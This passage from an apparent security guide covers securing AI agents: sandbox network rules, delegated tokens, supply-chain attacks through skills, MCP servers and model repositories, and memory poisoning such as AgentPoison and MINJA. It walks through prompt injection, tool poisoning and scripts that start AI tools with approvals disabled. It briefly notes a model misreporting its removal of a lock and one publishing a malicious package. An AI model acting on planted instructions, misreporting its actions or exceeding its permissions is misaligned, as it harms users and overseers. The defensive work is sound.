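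A prepared set of packages covers many programming tasks. GitLab's default image contains Git and the software needed to run five common programming languages. GitLab says a stricter version needs no external internet access while a flow runs, but anyone who needs extra system packages must build them into an image beforehand. GitLab also advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to its optional setup script, because the script runs before the sandbox starts and can read the login tokens of the user who triggered the job.

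Another approach is to install packages online and then disconnect. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) both let an operator change the network rules of a running sandbox without restarting it. The harness should confirm that the stricter rules are in force before it runs any untrusted code, and stop if they aren't. Installing a package can run third-party code, so the online stage needs an allowlist as well. Reconnecting later to send results is risky because a program still running in the sandbox can use the connection too, so it is safer for the harness to collect the results from outside.

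An operator can replace some of an agent's browsing with web pages saved in advance, which a local server supplies when the agent requests them. This works well for product manuals and public reports on known vulnerabilities, but not for sites that require a login or change with every visit. A saved page may still contain planted instructions, but a script that follows them has no direct connection for sending anything out.

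The company could download the reputation service's list of suspicious addresses every night, if the service offers one. The incident agent could then check db-3's unfamiliar contact offline, without revealing to an outside company which address the staff were investigating. The list would not include an address that an attacker started using that morning, so the harness might allow a live query when an address is not in the local copy.

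## Credentials and permissions

Once network rules let the incident agent reach a system, its credentials determine what it can do there. When the agent queries the log store, the store must identify the program making the query and the person, if any, that program is working for. An API key is not enough for this, because it proves only that the caller has a copy of the key.

### Four ways to identify an agent

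If an analyst asks the agent to investigate db-3, the easiest way to give it access is to run it in her account, where it can use her saved passwords and open sessions. It then has all her rights, and other systems can't distinguish its actions from hers. Other programs in her account can also use the agent. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories: The 29 Million Secret Problem* describes a malicious script that looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer, started them with their approval prompts turned off, and had them list files likely to hold keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script told the tools not to use administrator rights, which they hardly needed because people keep such files in their own folders.

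Alternatively, an administrator can create one service key and give it to every copy of the agent. This keeps the agent out of the analyst's personal files, but the log store can't identify which copy made a request or who wanted it. Replacing a stolen key also interrupts all the copies at once.

With a workload identity, the platform that starts each copy gives it a short-lived signed statement of what it is, so the copy doesn't need to store a permanent secret. The log store can then identify the copy, but still not the analyst. A delegated token identifies both and lists what the agent may do for her. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends giving agents their own identities and keeping records that link each action to the person who requested it. AWS sells a product for this, but the advice applies to any platform.

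### Exchanging tokens

The internet standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange defines how a program trades one token for another. For the query about db-3, the exchange could go like this:

1. The analyst signs in and opens the incident. The login server gives the harness a token that identifies her.
2. The platform gives this copy of the agent a token that identifies the copy.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the login server and requests permission to read db-3's connection records in the log store.
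4. The login server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that this agent may act for this analyst. It then decides which of the requested permissions to grant.
5. The login server issues a new token that identifies the analyst and the agent, works only at the log store, covers only db-3's records and expires in ten minutes.
6. The log store checks the token's signature, destination, scope and expiry time, runs the query and records both identities.

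If someone steals this token and presents it to the service that isolates hosts, the service will reject it. The harness should attach the token to the request itself and keep it out of the model's text, since planted instructions could otherwise get the model to repeat it.

The standard defines the messages but leaves the decision in step 4 to the login server, so a badly configured server could exchange a narrow token for a broad one.

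### The permission rule

A sound rule is to allow an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it, and it falls within the task. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that meet these three conditions, the agent's effective permission P is their intersection:

P = U ∩ A ∩ T

In the investigation of db-3, the rule might work out as follows:

| Request | Within the analyst's rights | Within the agent's rights | Within the task | Result |
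|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read db-3's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Isolate db-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed after approval |
| Read customer records on db-3 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change db-3's firewall rules | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Isolate db-8 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Without the check on the analyst's rights, any employee could use the agent to fetch records they aren't allowed to see. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The check on the task stops the agent from isolating db-8 by mistake, which a standing list of hosts might allow.

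The task's scope is the hardest part to define. If the agent could write its own scope after reading the logs, an attacker could plant a line in them that leads it to add the payroll server. The harness should take the scope from the original alert and require a person's approval to widen it. Investigations will often need that approval because intruders move between machines. Sometimes an alert starts the agent when there is no user, so the operator has to choose a role whose rights will count as the user's, ideally one with far fewer rights than an administrator.

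### Permissions for the incident agent

The agent should use separate tools for reading and acting, each with its own credential. If the two tools share one key, a flaw in the tool that reads logs could also let an attacker isolate hosts.

When the agent proposes isolating db-3, the harness shows the approver the host, the reason and the relevant log entries, which it fetches directly from the log store. The agent's own summary isn't enough, since Lim and Neo found a model that described removing a deliberate lock as a routine repair. After approval, the login server issues a token that can be used only once, and only to isolate db-3.

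Each token should stop working when its subtask ends. Once the agent has totalled db-3's traffic, the harness revokes the log token, even if six of its ten minutes remain. The time limit still matters in case the harness crashes before revoking the token. If the work takes longer than ten minutes, the harness requests a new token and the login server checks the permissions again.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage when hostile code runs in the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports two flaws, which Amazon has since fixed, in a helper that installs packages. A specially written package name could run commands in the sandbox, and researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used this to read temporary credentials for the role attached to the sandbox. An attacker who kept control of the sandbox could probably read the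 replacement credentials too. The microVM's isolation held, and the possible harm depended on what the role could do. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need Amazon's other services.

### What a stolen credential exposes

Suppose a thief steals either a 90-day key or a 10-minute token, and the theft is equally likely at any point in the credential's life. On average, the key has 45 days left and the token has 5 minutes. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by an automated attacker over four and a half days during the July break-in, or 2.7 a minute. At that rate, the thief could take about 176,000 actions with the key and 14 with the token.

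A thief limited to fourteen actions can still do serious harm, since isolating the payroll server takes only one. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use a stolen credential, and a narrow scope limits how much harm each action can do. The ten-minute token exposes only db-3's connection records, whereas a 90-day key to the whole log store exposes everything in it, including entries that arrive after the theft.

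Short lifetimes also help against thieves who collect credentials in bulk. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes one such theft, between 9 and 19 November 2026, which included 2,989 credentials for AI services. The attacker used AI to test the credentials and rank them by value, and paid for more attacks with the victims' accounts. Many ten-minute tokens would probably have expired before the attacker got to them, though a fully automated attack could use each one immediately. Repairing the servers wasn't enough to solve the problem because, as Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* points out, stolen secrets work until they expire or someone revokes them.

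A short-lived token offers much less protection if the thief can also renew it. Many login services issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months, so stealing one is nearly as useful as stealing the 90-day key.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key that never enters its sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer stores the key on the host, outside the microVM where the agent runs. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the agent sends its request with a placeholder where the key belongs. A proxy on the host is supposed to replace the placeholder with the real key only if the request is going to an approved destination. A script that searches the sandbox for keys should therefore find only the placeholder.

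The agent can still use the key through the proxy, however. Text planted by an attacker could get the agent to make expensive requests or, if a GitHub key allows it, delete code, and the proxy would add the key as usual. The key therefore needs narrow permissions, and the proxy may need rules about what each request can do.

Secrets can also get into the sandbox by other routes. According to Docker's release notes (2026), SSH sessions copied API keys from the developer's computer into the sandbox by default until version 0.37.1, released in July 2026. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes two more problems from October. In CVE-2026-105570, the proxy compared host names inconsistently and could fail to hide new access and refresh tokens in a login service's reply. In CVE-2026-105452, code in the sandbox could add its own credential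 beside the one the proxy supplied. The service might then process the request under an attacker's account, which could expose its data to the attacker.

### The flaw in Docker's kit approvals

A kit in Docker Sandboxes is a package of settings for an agent, including its permissions, network access and credentials. On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw that let a kit send a developer's real key to an attacker after a single earlier approval. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw, and the company's *CVE-2026-136998* describes it.

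When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), it checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, but didn't check the destination again. If an update to the kit replaced that service's address with an attacker's server, the proxy sent the real key there without asking for approval again. The log showed an allowed connection but didn't show that the proxy had added a key.

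The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Faisal reports that Endor Labs rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. It first appeared in version 0.43.0. The earlier version 0.39.0 came out on 19 August, so the flaw existed for less than three and a half months. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker had to control a kit the developer had already approved. This requirement narrows the risk, but such an attack is realistic against software that updates itself.

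The microVM worked as intended, and no code had to escape from it. The approval failed because it covered the service's name, while the danger depended on the address. Version 0.55.0 corrects this, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. The proxy must now follow the approved destinations, and API keys and OAuth logins need separate approvals. If a credential has no approved destination, Docker treats it as missing, so the check fails closed.

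An operator's own network allowlist might also have stopped the key from leaving, provided the kit couldn't change the list. According to Docker's release notes (2026), before version 0.54.0 a kit's list of permitted sites could replace the account's network policy in a cloud sandbox unless the user had set network rules when creating the sandbox.

Upgrading doesn't make a stolen key safe again. SC Media and PCQuest advise developers to review old approvals and replace any keys that may have leaked. Since Docker's log would not show a leak, the provider's billing and usage records are probably better evidence.

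### Four research designs

Researchers have proposed finer controls on what agents may do. Rashidi describes four relevant designs but gives a test result for only one.

PORTICO gives an agent a time-limited token for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends, similar to the log token above. This requires a reliable way to tell when the subtask has ended. If the agent decides, planted text might cause it to keep a subtask open.

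AgentBound limits what MCP servers may do, using permissions modelled on those of Android apps. It derives each server's permissions automatically from its source code, which saves administrators a lot of work. But the code may do things the server shouldn't. If a server secretly uploads files to its author, for example, an automatic policy might list uploading as a permission the server needs. A person still has to judge whether each permission is reasonable.

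SEAgent addresses confused deputy attacks between agents, in which one agent is tricked into using its authority on behalf of another that lacks it. Suppose one agent reads logs and another repairs servers. Only the repair agent is allowed to isolate hosts, but text planted in a log could lead the log reader to ask the repair agent to isolate one. SEAgent tracks how information moves between agents and tools, and combines mandatory rules, which agents can't relax, with rules about the attributes of each request. A suitable policy could refuse an isolation request that originated in a log entry written by an outsider. This works only if the system tracks every route between the agents, including shared files.

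The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. In its developers' tests, a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. The developers assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement software. The 0% is hard to interpret without knowing how much legitimate work the policy blocked, because a policy that refused every call would also produce 0%.

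All four designs assume that the policy is right. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey relies on an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in writing the policy. If an administrator means to permit isolation of db-3 but permits it for every database server, each design will enforce the broader permission. Such mistakes are probably common, since Chen and Lin found gaps in many denylists. AWS lets customers draft policies in ordinary language, review them and enforce them with formally verified software, but the verification can't show that the administrator wrote the right policy. Replaying past incidents, along with some requests that the policy should refuse, would catch some of these errors.

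### Approval fatigue

A person reviewing an agent's actions can catch one that a faulty policy allows, but only by considering it carefully. AWS warns that too many requests lead people to approve by reflex and shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail". Docker calculates that reviewing all 17,600 actions from the July break-in at 30 seconds each would take 147 hours. Those actions were reconstructed by investigators afterwards and were never approval requests, but a busy fleet of agents could generate that many requests.

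Suppose the incident agents handle 40 alerts a day, each with 50 log queries and one proposal to isolate a host. If staff spent 30 seconds approving each request, they would need 17 hours a day. If they approve only the isolations, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The queries then run without approval, limited by narrow read permissions, which is reasonable because reading logs can't disconnect a server.

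AWS suggests giving agents more freedom for particular operations as evidence builds up. The operator records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. It may later switch from approving actions in advance to reviewing them afterwards, and it can switch back. Outcomes are better evidence than people's decisions, because someone who approves everything will appear to agree with the agent even when it is wrong. The operator can also test reviewers by occasionally including a request that a careful reviewer should refuse.

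### Withdrawing access

How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If the log store checks only the signature and expiry time, a ten-minute token can keep working for up to ten minutes after staff revoke it. If the log store checks every request with the login server, revocation applies from the next request, but no query works while the login server is down. Caching each result for 30 seconds would reduce the load and limit the delay to about 30 seconds. The case for checking every request is stronger for the management service, because a single isolation request accepted after revocation could take a server offline.

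An open connection may outlast the credential used to open it. Docker Sandboxes has a setting that lets Claude Code use the developer's Chrome browser. Turning the setting off blocks new connections, but Docker tells users to also end existing browser sessions to revoke active access. A running script can also keep using data it has already fetched.

Revoked access sometimes returns. In CVE-2026-126330, Docker Sandboxes removed a network port's mapping when the operator asked but kept the original request, so a restart could reopen the port. Attackers may also create their own access. Clubic reports that the attacker in the November campaign added an SSH key to compromised machines. The key would still work after the owners had replaced every stolen password.

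Staff should stop the login server from issuing new tokens before they revoke the old ones, or the agent may get another. Then they need to close open sessions, stop running processes and look for keys, accounts or scheduled jobs that the agent or an intruder has added. They can check whether the revocation worked by trying a harmless request with the old credential. Someone must separately reconnect any host that the agent has isolated.

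If each copy of the incident agent has its own identity, staff can cut off the one that has gone wrong and leave the others working.

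## Tools, packages and model files from outside suppliers

Narrow credentials limit what a program can do, but a program can still misuse the permissions it has, and other people wrote most of the programs that use the incident agent's credentials. Its e-mail tool, for example, needs permission to send messages, and the tool's author could use that permission to send himself copies. An operator therefore needs a list of everything the installation takes from outside, including text, because an agent may act on what it reads.

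| Component | What runs as code | What steers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Nothing, in formats that hold only data; some older formats can run code on loading | The weights, which shape every reply |
| Harness | All of it | The built-in system prompt |
| MCP server | The server, on the operator's machine or the supplier's | Tool names, descriptions and results |
| Skill | Any scripts it contains | Its written instructions |
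| Code package | The library, and sometimes a script that runs on installation | Documentation and error messages that the agent reads |
| Container image | Every program the agent starts from it | Any instruction files that the harness loads |

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular kind of task. Most skills contain only text. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from three of its four sources. In the fourth, ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, 44.1% of skills had scripts.

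Text can do as much damage as code if it leads the agent to run a command. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills. Of the 632 harmful elements in those skills, 84.2% were in the instruction file, where a scanner that reads only scripts would miss them. Tool descriptions carry the same risk. Kim and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for both instructions hidden in a tool's description and harmful code in the tool itself. According to the security research group Unit 42, a malicious skill can also act through sessions where the agent has already logged in.

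### Agents that install their own software

An engineer who adds a package to a project types its name, sees the version and has a chance to wonder who made it. If the incident agent's script fails because a library is missing, the agent can read the error, install a library and rerun the script within seconds, without anyone seeing the library's name. The model may have generated the wrong name, and an attacker may have registered that name in advance. An attacker could also supply a name by planting a line in the logs the agent reads.

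In June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, summarised a case of this kind. A skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" led both developers and AI agents to run malicious installation steps, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills.

The human check was never very strong, since few people read a package's code before installing it. But a person can at least look up whether a company really publishes the tool under its name. An operator can keep that check by letting the agent request packages but not approve them. The package mirror then serves only what staff have accepted, and the agent waits for approval or works without the package. Restricting the agent's ability to publish packages also matters, since a Claude model published a malicious one during a test in 2026.

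### An e-mail tool with one extra line

The postmark-mcp package let agents send messages through Postmark, an e-mail delivery service. It was on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Users trusted the name, but Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. Koi, a security company that sells a package-screening service, discovered the attack. It found that the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code and published it under the same name. The early versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

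ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. Users therefore had only about two days to develop the trust that Koi describes as built up over 15 versions and then betrayed.

Nobody has established how many organisations lost messages. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. The news site Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, and some downloads usually come from automated systems or repeat installations. Every installed copy kept working after the package was removed from npm.

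Checking Postmark's own documentation before installation would have stopped the theft. People who already had the package would have avoided the extra line by staying on an earlier version. A proxy that compared each message's recipients with those the agent had asked for would also have caught the copies. A network allowlist would not have stopped them, because they went out through Postmark, the tool's one legitimate destination.

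Checking a package's name protects only against impostors. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a database entry, describes a fake version of an MCP server for the Postgres database that ran code when installed. A careful reader could have spotted the wrong name. But OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of an MCP server under the real package name of Postman, a company that makes tools for software interfaces.

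### A stolen publishing token

Attackers also compromised the genuine package of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, Strumpflohner explains that they exploited an automated workflow in the Nx code repository on GitHub and stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm. On 26 August 2025 they used the token to publish malicious versions outside the normal release process. A script in these versions ran on installation, searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them to public repositories. It also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search.

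Strumpflohner says that the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, says just over five. Strumpflohner also says the package is installed about 6 million times a week, while Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, give 4.6 million weekly downloads. If installations were spread evenly over the week, four hours at the higher rate or just over five at the lower would both mean roughly 140,000 during the attack. Many of those would have fetched an older version, so the number of victims was probably far smaller. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* puts it at thousands of developers. The security company Wiz, cited by BeyondMachines, counted more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

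A project that had fixed its version of Nx and didn't update that night would not have installed the malicious versions itself. But Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that an Nx extension for a code editor installed them automatically, and a project's settings may not control what an extension downloads. Blocking installation scripts, or waiting a day before accepting new releases, would have protected the other projects. Nx has since replaced the stored token with a system that ties publishing to its release pipeline, and now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

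### A copy of an OpenAI model

Model repositories on Hugging Face can include scripts for loading the files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description copied the original almost word for word but added an instruction to run a loading script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error.

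The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Popularity on the site was not evidence that the repository was safe, and the number of real victims is unknown.

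The script fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing page each time it ran, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. Recording exactly which files a user had downloaded would therefore have given no protection. Users could have protected themselves by checking that the account belonged to OpenAI, or by running the script in a sandbox with no network access and no saved passwords.

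### Pinning and signing

Suppose the incident agent needs a library for reading an unusual log format. An engineer examines version 2.3 and records its hash in a lock file, along with the hashes of every package it depends on. Whenever the agent's environment is rebuilt, the installer computes the hash of each download and rejects any that doesn't match the recorded one. This practice, called pinning, also works for model files and container images. Skills should also be pinned to a hash rather than a link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in marketplace listings that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names an attacker could have taken over.

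A pin guarantees that the file hasn't changed, so if the engineer pinned a malicious version, the installer will keep installing it. A pin also can't cover an MCP server that runs on its supplier's machines, because the supplier can change the code without sending the operator a new file. The harness can at least hash the tool descriptions and ask for approval when they change.

Somebody still has to decide whether to trust version 2.4 when it comes out, and a digital signature helps with part of that decision. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Long-lived private keys are easy to steal or lose, so Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces them with temporary ones:

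1. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher signs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account for about ten minutes.
3. The publisher signs the file's hash and records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, then discards the private key.
4. The installer checks the signature and the certificate, and uses the log to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
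5. The installer compares the account in the certificate with the one it expects for this package.

The last step is easy to leave out, but an installer that accepts any valid signature will accept a file that an attacker signed with their own account.

A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and sometimes scripts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model-signing project therefore lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. Verification fails if someone replaces a file or adds another.

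A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be harmful. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 properly, and every check would have passed. Docker's kit approvals had a related flaw, since an update from an approved source could change where a key went.

### Build records, inventories and waiting

Build provenance adds a record of how a file was made. The build service signs a statement that it produced a file with a given hash from a particular version of the source code, using a particular workflow. SLSA, a public framework for such statements, defines levels of assurance. The first build level requires only that the statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that malicious code in a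 build can't forge a statement.

The fake Nx versions had no provenance statements, which is how the Nx team recognised that they hadn't come from its pipeline. But npm still installs packages that lack them, as Strumpflohner notes, so users weren't protected. An installer that refused any Nx release without provenance would have blocked the attack. The installer should also check that the release was built from the expected branch. The attackers had managed to run Nx's real publishing workflow on a branch of their own, and an installer that checked only the repository and the workflow might accept a file built that way.

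A software bill of materials is a list of all the components in a product, with their versions and usually their hashes. It doesn't block attacks, but after the Nx attack, a company with complete lists could have searched them for the affected versions in minutes. For agents, the list has to include models, skills and MCP servers, which Koi says are missing from companies' inventories.

Safe model formats are designed to stop model files from running code when they are loaded. Pickle, a Python format long used for model weights, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can run any program. Safetensors stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so loading a file doesn't run code from it unless the loading software has a flaw. The format doesn't protect against weights trained to misbehave, or against a script in the same folder, like the one in the fake OpenAI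 repository.

The easiest control may be to delay installing new releases. Some installers can ignore any release younger than a set number of days. A one-day delay would have been more than enough in the Nx case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's public report on postmark-mcp to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, so a seven-day delay would have ended one day too early. Waiting relies on someone else installing or examining the release first. It also delays security fixes, so operators need a way to approve urgent updates by hand.

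### Counting malicious skills

Marketplaces also scan what they distribute, but the results vary so much that they are hard to use. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, marketplaces' scanners marked between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills as suspicious. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 (0.12% of those examined) were flagged by all five.

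Studies that check what the scanners flag find far fewer malicious skills. Liu and colleagues searched the skills in two registries for suspicious patterns, ran the matches in containers with fake credentials, and had two researchers review any that behaved suspiciously. In *MalSkills* (2026), which tests a detection tool on skills from seven registries, two people also examined every alert. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an earlier audit by Koi covered all of ClawHub.

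| Survey | Skills examined | Flagged by software | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News, on Koi's audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Not given | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 620 | 400 (0.27%) |

The high figure for ClawHub comes mostly from one campaign, since 335 of the 341 skills used fake prerequisites to install the same password-stealing program. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns, mostly using familiar methods. In Liu and colleagues' study, one attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases. An attacker who uploads the same skill under a hundred names raises these percentages without necessarily reaching more people. *Technical Report* (2026), by researchers at the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious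 skills by hand and counted such copies separately. The number of real installations would measure the danger better but is harder to get.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because malicious skills are rare. *MalSkills* wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of all the harmless skills, yet 220 of the 620 skills it flagged (35%) were harmless. Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of their detections were correct, but on a test set that was half malicious. That figure also looks slightly too high. They report an average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds, or three in total, and with 150 malicious skills in the set, at most 98.0% of the detections could be correct.

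Missed cases could matter more. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds at a time. They then reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. If all those triggers were harmful, about 4% of skills in the registries would be malicious, not 0.16%. That assumption is extreme, but the researchers call their 157 cases a lower bound. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid a harmful purpose behind useful functions, so concealment is a real problem, though not a very common one. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) adds that marketplaces may remove the worst examples before researchers collect their samples.

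Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by checking whether a flagged skill fits the software project around it. In 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, a language model compared the skill with its repository, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill, which a marketplace could easily afford. But the sample left out ClawHub, where the known campaigns had been, and the model read only a few hundred lines from each project. Two reviewers agreed that all 18 repositories they inspected were harmless, but 18 is too few to rule out the occasional well-disguised attack. An attacker who knows about the check can also write a convincing project to go with the skill.

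The surveys support blocking the marketplaces altogether for the incident agent and having staff read each skill in full and pin it. This is practical because the agent needs only a handful of skills.

### A flaw in the model server

The software that runs the model can also have flaws. Ollama is a popular program for running downloadable models on one's own machines. When it downloads a model, it receives a list of the model's files, each identified by its hash, and uses the hash in the file's name on disk. Versions before 0.1.34 didn't check that the hashes were valid, so a malicious model registry could send a file path instead and make Ollama write files outside its model folder. On some installations, this allowed an attacker to run code on the server. Wiz discovered the flaw, CVE-2024-37032, in 2024.

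The developers fixed the flaw by rejecting anything that doesn't have the exact form of a hash. Pinning would not have helped, because the error occurred while Ollama was handling the list, before it compared any file contents. An operator could have limited the damage by allowing downloads only from a trusted registry, blocking requests from strangers, and running the server without administrator rights. The incident agent's model server should have at least these protections, since every alert and log entry that the agent reads passes through it.

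## Protecting memory and incoming data

An agent can go wrong because of what it reads, even when every program and model file is genuine. A log viewer only displays a log line, but the incident agent reads the same line before choosing its next step, so whoever wrote the line has some influence over that step. Log lines, web pages and stored notes are therefore part of the agent's operating environment and need protection just as its files and settings do.

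An attacker can use data against an agent in three ways. Prompt injection plants an instruction in something the agent reads. Source poisoning, which Abuadbba and colleagues call environmental poisoning, falsifies the information itself. In their example, which involves no instruction, the agent pulls logs from a compromised system that hides the signs of a break-in. Memory poisoning puts false information into the agent's own notes. All three are failures of integrity, because the agent trusts data more than its origin warrants.

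Prompt injection, memory poisoning and poisoned data sources differ mainly in how long their effects last. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an attacker has to get an injected instruction into the model's input every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Deleting the message that a false note came from doesn't remove the note from memory. A poisoned source misleads every agent that reads it until somebody corrects it.

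### A false note about host A

An intruder who controls host A could plant the false memory entry from Abuadbba and colleagues discussed earlier, "host A is already isolated", by getting that claim into a log the agent reads. When the task ends, the harness has the model summarise the session for memory. If the summary repeats the claim without its source, the note will look like something the agent established itself.

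The next day, host A starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The harness searches the memory for entries about host A and adds the note to the model's input, next to the alert. The model infers that an isolated machine can't be sending anything, treats the alert as out of date and closes the ticket without requesting that host A be isolated.

Most of the controls in earlier sections can't help here. Approvals, narrow tokens and network rules all examine actions that the agent attempts, and the harm comes from an action it doesn't attempt. The harness could still catch the error at three points:

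| When | What the harness checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the note | Whether the claim's source has authority over host A's status | Only log text that an outsider could have written |
| The agent retrieves the note | Host A's current status in the management service | Host A is still connected |
| The agent closes the alert | Proof of isolation from the management service | No such proof, so the alert stays open |

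The check at closing is the most useful because it works however the false belief arose. It also catches a note that was true when the agent wrote it but became false when staff reconnected the host. For this check to work, the designer has to treat closing an alert as an action that needs permission. Abuadbba and colleagues also mention a false entry that marks a certain type of alert as always benign. No service can confirm or refute such a rule, so a person should approve it, and the harness should store it where the agent can't write.

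### The first attacks on agent memory

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could write malicious records directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attack also required a particular phrase, the trigger, in the user's request. Agents commonly retrieve the records whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are closest to the request's embedding. The researchers chose triggers that moved the request's embedding close to those of the malicious records and away from those of ordinary ones.

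The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, with malicious records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The agents retrieved those records 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure.

A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that lets an ordinary user poison an agent's shared memory without direct access to the memory store. The attacker's requests lead the agent to record false reasoning, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number, and the agent later follows that record when answering other users. Across three agents, for shopping, health records and general questions, MINJA got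 its records stored 98.2% of the time and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time. User feedback helped determine which records the agents kept, but this gives no protection when the user is the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent an attacker from directly poisoning other users' memory, though the attacker could still take over someone's account.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. With the genuine records in memory, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B. The study used only one pair of patients. It also describes 50 attack prompts, but no whole number of successes out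 of 50 gives 6.67%, so that result probably comes from fewer trials.

### Poisoning from outside

Experiments in 2026 show that an outsider can poison an agent's memory by sending an e-mail, although Kim and colleagues' survey lists memory poisoning as an attack by someone who can already reach the agent's internals.

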